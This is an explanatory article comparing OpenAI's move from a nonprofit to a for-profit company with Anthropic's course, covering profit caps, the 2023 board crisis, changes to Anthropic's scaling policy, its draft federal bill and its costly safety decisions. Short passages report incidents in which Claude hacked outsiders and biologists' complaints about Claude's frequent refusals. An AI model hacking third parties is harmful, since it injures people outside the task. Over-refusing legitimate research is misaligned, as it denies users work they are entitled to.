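# Anthropic and OpenAI compared: is Anthropic repeating OpenAI's path from safety mission to commercial company?

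## How OpenAI changed, and why Anthropic's founders left

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are San Francisco companies that build large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots and coding assistants. Both say their mission is to ensure that very powerful AI turns out well for humanity. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a for-profit company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It went public in November 2026 in the largest share offering on record.

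### A nonprofit that needed billions

Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk were OpenAI's first co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it was a nonprofit so that its researchers could concentrate on doing good without owing anyone a financial return. It said it would encourage them to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

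The founders underestimated the cost, and by 2021 donors had given only about $133 million of what they had pledged. Meanwhile, OpenAI's researchers had found that the most impressive results came from using the most computing power. By March 2019 the organization thought it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, but as a nonprofit it couldn't offer investors a return.

OpenAI created a new kind of company, which it called "capped-profit" (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything above that belonged to the original nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times the money they put in. If a $10 million investment came to be worth $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

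TechCrunch ran the same $10 million example at the time and reported complaints that the profit was limited in name only. Its writer thought a cap of 10 or 20 times might have limited it in practice. OpenAI argued that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors, so most of the money would still go to the nonprofit. It also expected lower caps in later rounds. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the evidence, OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor concerned, and Altman said in 2021 that the figure was down to single digits. But The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compound, a 100-fold cap becomes a 207-fold cap after four of them.

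The 2019 design had other protections. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors signed documents, with a warning in a large purple box, accepting that the mission came first even if they lost their money. But OpenAI also wrote in its announcement that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes", so it was promising to keep the mission but not the structure.

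Microsoft invested its first $1 billion four months later. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) conceded that the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, but said this would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to license some of the technology it developed before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system able to master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling this technology and its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. OpenAI avoided building products for about a year. In 2020 it released GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and soon began selling access to it.

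### The departure of late 2020

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had led the GPT-3 project. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave him 50 to 60% of its computing power to build the model, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project. The group had said the project would probably focus less on product development and more on research, and Altman wished them well.

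Amodei's sister Daniela, who had co-led the language-model work, also left, as did the policy director Jack Clark and the researcher Chris Olah. Commenters on a forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, kept a running list of departures that also included Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Most of the people on the list ended up at Anthropic.

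The founders' reasons for leaving are still disputed, and Amodei's own account has changed in emphasis. In an interview published as Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he described a group who trusted each other, wanted to work together, and believed more strongly than their colleagues in two ideas: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them safe would take something besides scale. He accused no one in that answer. By 2025 he was telling Big Technology that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and sincere, and that under leaders who are not, "you're just contributing to something bad." In June 2026, in Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said that there had been disagreements over safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave." He said he left because of dishonesty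 and the feeling that OpenAI's leaders did not hold the values they professed (Business Today, 2026, also carried part of these remarks). Either the rivalry had made him more candid by then or it had affected his memory, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

Amodei has flatly denied the popular explanation that the group left because it objected to the Microsoft deal, or to making money at all. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, he said that there had been plenty of argument over how to do the Microsoft deal, but that his group had built the model OpenAI commercialized and that he had helped commercialize it. His concern was how to do so cautiously and honestly. Clark's conduct fits this account. In March 2019, as OpenAI's policy director, he explained the capped-profit company to TechCrunch and said that staff had been discussing it for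 more than a year.

The denial is a little too simple, though. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo dividing AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the technology's dangers. He put OpenAI in the market group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. So he accepted some commerce but thought OpenAI had too much of it.

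The details of that memo come from a Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. It is also the main source for the least flattering explanation, that the founders left over a quarrel about power and credit. Hagey and Jin report that staff cuts in 2017, made at Musk's prompting, horrified Amodei. They also report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had an idea for selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which Amodei thought close to treason. By their account, Altman promised Amodei in 2018 that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge, and Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him. The Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Dario was angry to be left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Altman accused the siblings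 of encouraging complaints about him to the board and named another executive as his source. When she contradicted him in front of them, he denied having said so. At the end of 2020, Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

Almost all of this comes from unnamed current and former employees of the two companies and people close to their leaders. One exception is a November 2019 email in which Altman told the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed not to disparage other people's projects. Clark also gave the general picture some support on the record, telling Big Technology that the group had been spending half its time trying to convince colleagues of its views. The claim that Amodei's talk of safety was a bid for control of the company comes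 from unnamed people in the same profile.

The named witnesses are not neutral either, because they run a competitor that markets itself as the trustworthy one. Still, the accounts conflict less than they seem to, since anyone who expects AGI soon and believes the people in charge of it are dishonest will care a great deal about who reports to whom. The evidence does not support the simplest version of the story, in which safety researchers quit because OpenAI had started to make money, since those researchers had built what it was selling. An OpenAI spokesperson made a related point against them, telling Big Technology that the company's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic."

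### Five days in November 2023

The 2019 structure faced its major test three years after the split. By then Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and ChatGPT had made the company famous. The nonprofit's board had shrunk to six people: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

The outsiders had come to distrust Altman. In one example from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's book on OpenAI, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Toner has since said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever, who had his own grievances, sent the three outsiders a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

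On Friday, November 17, those four directors dismissed Altman by video call and removed Brockman as chairman. In their public statement, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before everyone else. Brockman resigned the same day, and over the weekend executives and investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. The board refused, and on Sunday night it appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. The company indicated that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

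That offer gave the staff an alternative to staying, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Besides loyalty, employees had a possible financial motive. They had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen.

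The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned after what Fortune (2025) calls "a brief stint at Microsoft". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. The software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined the board, and Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, it concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their rights, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It is therefore not entirely fair to describe the episode as safety losing to money, but it did show the limits of the nonprofit's control. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive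 without consulting investors, and they used it, but they could not stop the staff from leaving for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and had offered them jobs.

### The superalignment promise

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI made its most concrete promise about safety. It set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power acquired later, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more.

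The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the group and said it was spreading the work through its other research teams. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and would do it. Days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team had never received anything near its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike's on-the-record complaint agrees with their account, and OpenAI has published no figures to contradict it. By August, Leike had joined Anthropic and, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

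### The end of the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to undo most of the 2019 arrangement. Its business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding. The plan would remove the profit cap and end the nonprofit's control of the business. In exchange, the nonprofit would receive shares, which it could use to fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI again gave its need for capital as the reason. It needed more than it had imagined, and investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares.

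Former employees and others objected in an open letter, "Not For Private Gain." They argued that control of the company was worth more to the mission than any amount of stock, and asked the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, to stop the plan. Both officials have a duty to ensure that charities use their assets for the purposes they were set up for. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Taylor, by then chairman, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense now that there were many.

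OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received 26% of the shares. Microsoft held 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Removing the cap changed who gets the money if OpenAI succeeds on the scale it once predicted. If the capped claims of all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion (OpenAI has not published the real sum), the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules until the company had paid out that trillion, and every dollar afterwards. It now has 26% of the shares, so it receives 26 cents of every dollar from the start. On that assumption, the nonprofit is better off with shares if the total is below about $1.35 trillion, and worse off above that. At $10 trillion, it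 would have received $9 trillion under the cap but receives $2.6 trillion without it, not counting a right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit therefore made a decent bargain on ordinary expectations, but gave up most of what it had if OpenAI meets the expectations it used in 2019 to defend the cap.

The attorneys general allowed the deal on several conditions. The corporation must have the same mission as the nonprofit. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' returns, which is stricter than the balancing the law requires of other PBCs. The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model. OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state. The Foundation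 also had a year to find at least two directors who were not on the corporation's board, and in April 2026 it had one such director.

### Musk's suit and the delayed share offering

Musk had been trying to stop these changes in court. He had left the board in 2018, and in 2024 he sued over the $38 million he had given OpenAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and he asked for damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman to be removed from the board. Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he had failed to get control of it. The three-week trial in Oakland also revealed that Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

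On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it that day and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

OpenAI won the case because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. That finding ended the case before anyone weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had betrayed a charity. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped the founders do so, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted in bad faith by hiring away its staff for a rival.

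The verdict removed a large obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public. Three weeks later the company confirmed that it had filed for an offering, but said the offering might take a while because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman postponed the offering until 2027, and Anthropic went public first.

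## The case that Anthropic is repeating OpenAI's path

People who think Anthropic is turning into OpenAI, the company its founders left, mostly point to promises Anthropic has changed. They also have a theory of why a company in Anthropic's position might abandon its promises even if its leaders are sincere.

### Amoral drift

The Harvard Law Review published the theory in 2025 as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales on why public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, a tendency they call amoral drift.

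Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders care about harm only as far as they feel responsible for it. Suppose a clean company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who would make it more profitable by polluting a river offers $110. A woman who owns 50 of its ten million shares gains $500 by selling. She may value the river at far more than $500 and would save it if the decision were hers alone. But her 50 shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so if she refuses, she gives up the $500 and the bidder pollutes the river anyway. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep control expect this and start polluting first. Even without a bidder, many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximize share value.

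The usual remedies take power away from shareholders. A founder can write the mission into the company's charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or hand control to a board like a charity's. OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and help choose the company's directors.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against pressure from investors but overlooked "superstakeholders", the employees and cloud suppliers who also gain from higher profits and can cripple the company by leaving. They hold this position because a young AI company can't afford to pay cash for all the researchers and computing power it needs, so it pays partly in shares. OpenAI's board didn't answer to shareholders in November 2023, yet it gave in to pressure from staff and Microsoft within five days.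 Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, could put similar pressure on its board.

The article describes its account of that week as speculation, and OpenAI's employees could have wanted Altman back without wanting less safety. Some evidence from Anthropic also suggests that owning shares doesn't automatically make researchers push for profit. In 2024 the company was lobbying to weaken SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, until its own staff objected and its leaders softened their opposition. That account comes from a harsh critic of the company's lobbying, who had no obvious reason to flatter the staff. However, the staff's shares were worth far less then.

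### The money

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It raised $81.3 billion in its share offering and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The two sums would cover about 12% of the commitments. Unless Anthropic can get out of some of its contracts, it needs revenue to keep growing fast, and a long delay in releasing a model would cost it much more than in 2023.

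Each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of this wealth still depends on the share price.

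The Harvard article treated ordinary shareholders as almost no threat, because both companies were private when it came out. Anthropic now has public shareholders as well as superstakeholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, its share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company.

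All this describes pressure, and a company can resist pressure. To judge whether Anthropic has, one has to look at what it promised.

### Staying behind the frontier

The earliest disputed promise, which Anthropic may never quite have made, was that it would not push the frontier, meaning that it would not release models more capable than its competitors'. Several people who talked to Dario Amodei in the company's first years came away believing this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors, understood it as a commitment. The writer Gwern Branwen, who discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in October 2022, remembered a policy of building the most capable models for safety research but giving the public access only to "second-best models."

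Anthropic's published position was vaguer. In a March 2023 statement on safety, it said it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities." It added that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account advanced the frontier, and many later releases have done the same. Anthropic announced no change of policy. Some employees have since said that there was never an explicit commitment, only a priority the company had at the time.

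No public document settles who is right. One listener could have misheard Amodei, but several are less likely to have done so, and Moskovitz had reason to listen carefully because he was investing in the company. Perhaps Amodei changed his mind without telling them, or spoke loosely enough to reassure people without committing himself. Either would be a bad sign in a company that asks the public to trust it.

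Amodei now presents being at the frontier as something Anthropic always planned. In October 2026, he wrote that Anthropic's strategy had "always been" a race to the top, in which a careful company pushes its rivals to adopt higher standards, and that this depends on being at the frontier (reported in Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*). A month later, he softened this slightly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. He also conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field."

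Other critics think drift is not needed to explain Anthropic's behavior, because its founders were "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. Four of the seven founders co-wrote a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which drew competitors' attention to how much language models improve with more data and computing power. Several of them then built GPT-3 and published how they had done it. These critics doubt that someone else would have done the same just as soon, because Google did not treat language models as an emergency until ChatGPT came out.

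An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to an essay making this argument. The employee called the essay one-sided, said many of its factual claims were wrong, and said they would have "quit and spoken out years ago" if it were right. But the reply did not go through most of the claims, and it relied partly on information that outsiders can't see. The critics have strong evidence about what the founders built at OpenAI, though how many years that work cut from the AI race is guesswork. If the critics are right, "repeating" is the wrong word for what Anthropic is doing, because its founders helped set OpenAI on its path.

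### The Responsible Scaling Policy

By 2024 Anthropic's staff were describing a different kind of restraint. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's alignment work, wrote that March that Anthropic would "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP." The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's own set of rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic could now build the most powerful model in the world if it had the required safeguards, so this restraint depended on whether the company would stop when it didn't have them.

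In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. It also promised to write the tests for each level of danger before it trained models that had reached the level below. Anthropic removed both promises from later versions. Critics who compared the texts found that it neither announced the first removal nor included it in its list of changes, and that it acknowledged the second only in a later version's list. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company also narrowed the security rules that would apply to the model. The rules no longer required protection against theft by employees with any access to the systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

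The third version, from February 2026, made the largest change. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, says that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also objects to the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, which he calls weaker, and says that nothing in it binds the company's internal use of models. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei answers that the company needed flexibility on both.

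A serious argument for flexibility is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones, and Amodei also worries about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the reason to promise a pause in advance was to bind the company later, when pausing would be expensive. Its promise to manage its finances to allow for a pause would be especially useful now that it has $895 billion in spending commitments.

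The change also weakens the policy as a test of the company's good faith. The employee who defended Anthropic had listed a "severe or willful violation" of the policy among the grounds for quitting. Another commenter asked what could count as a violation if the company would change the policy whenever it became too burdensome.

Amodei has since made new promises. In his November essay, he said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a "first small step." Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likened the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei said the company would take "as long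 as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. This promise is much broader than the 14-day rule, but he gave no test for when the company would have to wait.

### The draft bill

Anthropic has also changed what it asks of governments. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and audits during training and require models to pass certain standards before release. In 2025 he publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but by then he wanted any such laws to focus narrowly on transparency.

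On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden a good deal of state law. Calvin thought some of its language was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models, while the federal government would have to meet a very high standard to block one itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill.

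Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language. He said Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that anyone who circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what they would accept.

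Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In a December 7 post, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei admitted that the document should not have looked like a finished bill and that its override of state law was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation, and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing and audits, which is close to what he told the Senate in 2023.

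Anthropic backed down quickly, which counts in its favor. Still, the draft is good evidence of what the company was willing to settle for when it expected only a few congressional offices to read it.

### Calvin's list

The bill and the safety policy are two of nine items that Calvin raised in October 2026 when he asked Anthropic what kind of company it really was. Four others concern its business and research. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. It also says Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.

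Calvin also cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. In it, Anthropic wrote that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration and not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Calvin's list also included the company's comment, after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place."

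Amodei replied at length on October 21. He thanked Calvin, agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better, and took responsibility for them. He answered the rest partly with a list of nine safety decisions that had cost the company money, which he thought far outweighed Calvin's nine. He said the chips, the computing deals and the AI research were ordinary business and predated his September essay calling on the industry to slow down.

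The dates help defend Amodei against a charge of hypocrisy, but they don't reduce the pressure on the company, which still has to pay for the computing power. It is also odd to call all four items ordinary business. Designing chips may be, but using Claude to develop its successors is a process whose speed Amodei himself now wants to limit.

### The break with safety researchers

Some former supporters of Anthropic have turned against it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day of the share offering, Coxon spoke outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems on their own. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher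 at OpenAI, says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

Adler's remark is second-hand and less damning than it sounds, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably be fatal should worry most about whichever company is ahead, however careful it is. The more ordinary complaints in Nolan's report may be stronger evidence. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center."

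So far this is milder than the breakup of OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024. But for some years outsiders could infer little from the silence of former Anthropic employees, because the company had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it or reveal that they had signed. OpenAI's use of similar agreements became public in May 2024, and it withdrew them. Anthropic addressed its own only that July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, publicly disclosed them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then said such agreements conflicted with the company's mission and it would not enforce them. He also said some had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said his was very explicit that he could not.

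### Growth and changed promises

Much of what alarms the critics is only Anthropic's growth. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and became a different kind of organization when it took investors' money, whereas Anthropic was a company with investors from the start. Its chips, computing contracts, share offering and rich employees don't break any promises, though they make some harder to keep. It is hard to argue that Anthropic still fits the mostly public-good ideal of Amodei's 2020 memo, but that was a private opinion he never pledged to follow.

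The two companies are more alike in how they have treated promises about the future. OpenAI capped its investors' returns when those returns were far below the cap, and removed the cap once the company was valuable enough for it to matter. Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked the right safeguards, at a time when its models were too weak for the promise to restrict it. It withdrew the promise when its models were much stronger and a pause would have been much more expensive. The theory of amoral drift predicts this pattern. But nobody has shown that employees, investors or cloud suppliers asked for the change, and Anthropic's leaders may have made it for the reason they gave.

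The timing complicates both sides' arguments. According to Amodei, Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, the same month it issued the third version of the policy. It then withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks.

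## The case that Anthropic is avoiding OpenAI's path

Amodei mainly answers these criticisms by saying that Anthropic always meant to be a commercial company at the frontier, because its plan for making AI safer requires it. If so, its growth alone is not evidence that it has drifted from its mission. It matters more whether Anthropic gives up money or speed for safety, and whether other companies then do the same.

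### The race to the top

The theory assumes that several companies and governments can build very powerful AI, and that some of them will do so whatever Anthropic does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei's middle way is to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety.

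Anthropic could influence other companies in part by publishing its work, since rivals can copy safety techniques and the public can read risk reports. But Amodei dwells more on hiring. He says many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. To have this effect, a company has to attract researchers. The best ones want to work on the best models, which take enormous computing power, and Anthropic pays for that by selling Claude.

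In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the hiring mechanism but worries that some candidates mention a safety practice to improve their chances of getting the job.

OpenAI said in 2019 that building a product would mean changing its focus. Anthropic never said this about itself, so it can't be accused of contradicting itself by selling products. But this also makes it hard to test the theory that commercial success helps Anthropic's safety mission, because almost anything that makes the company richer can count as helping. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) suggests comparing how fast AI capabilities spread between companies with how fast safety practices do. Dubach thought in May that capabilities were spreading faster. Amodei prefers to point to what Anthropic has given up, and in his October reply to Calvin he listed nine decisions from the past year that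 meant giving something up.

### What the decisions cost

An older example is the first Claude, which Anthropic trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic didn't offer Claude to the public until the following March. The founders and early investors may have lost the chance to own the first famous chatbot, but the delay is better evidence of caution than of a willingness to lose money. They probably didn't know how much they were giving up, since ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI too. Anthropic was also little more than a year old and may not have been ready to serve millions of people.

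Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When the Defense Department tried to renegotiate them, Anthropic refused, knowing what it could lose, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk." Dubach reports that on March 26, 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's action, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation."

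The court also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, meaning fair procedures. But the injunction was preliminary, so it restrained the government only while the case continued and did not settle the dispute.

The refusal is the best evidence in Anthropic's favor. When a very powerful customer demanded that Anthropic drop a promise, the company went to court instead. The company and its shareholders bear the cost of refusing, which nobody has publicly totaled. Anthropic handled the pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy quite differently. It also had other reasons to refuse the customer, since giving in could have driven away employees and damaged the reputation it uses to recruit. But the race to the top is supposed to work through such pressures, so if they helped Anthropic keep its word, the theory worked. The dispute was about how a customer could use a finished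 model, though, and a company might keep its promises about use while still building the next model too fast.

Anthropic lost time in the AI race by withholding Mythos. From February to June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use the models. Constantin quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the delay gained defenders only months. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to wait, because a wave of attacks carried out with Claude would have been a disaster for a company preparing to sell shares. And it could still use Mythos to build its next model while withholding it from customers.

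Anthropic's strict biological safeguards inconvenience customers most. According to Amodei, biologists joke about how much Claude refuses, and rivals use the refusals as a selling point against Anthropic. He says the company has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Anthropic has a commercial motive to avoid blame for such an attack, but so does every AI company, and by his account Anthropic is unusually strict. However, in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous material, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

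The political decisions are harder to value in dollars. Anthropic supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei says this was politically dangerous at the time and that Anthropic argued for a stronger version. Anthropic already published such a framework, so complying would require little change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks too, so Anthropic was probably not trying to burden them. Still, Anthropic deserves less credit for supporting SB 53 in light of the draft bill of October 2026.

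Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, which costs it sales, and it supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Its support for the limits puts Amodei at odds with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Dubach counts Huang among the two or three people who can directly affect Anthropic's supply of computing power. But the limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them is weak evidence that Anthropic is sacrificing its own interests.

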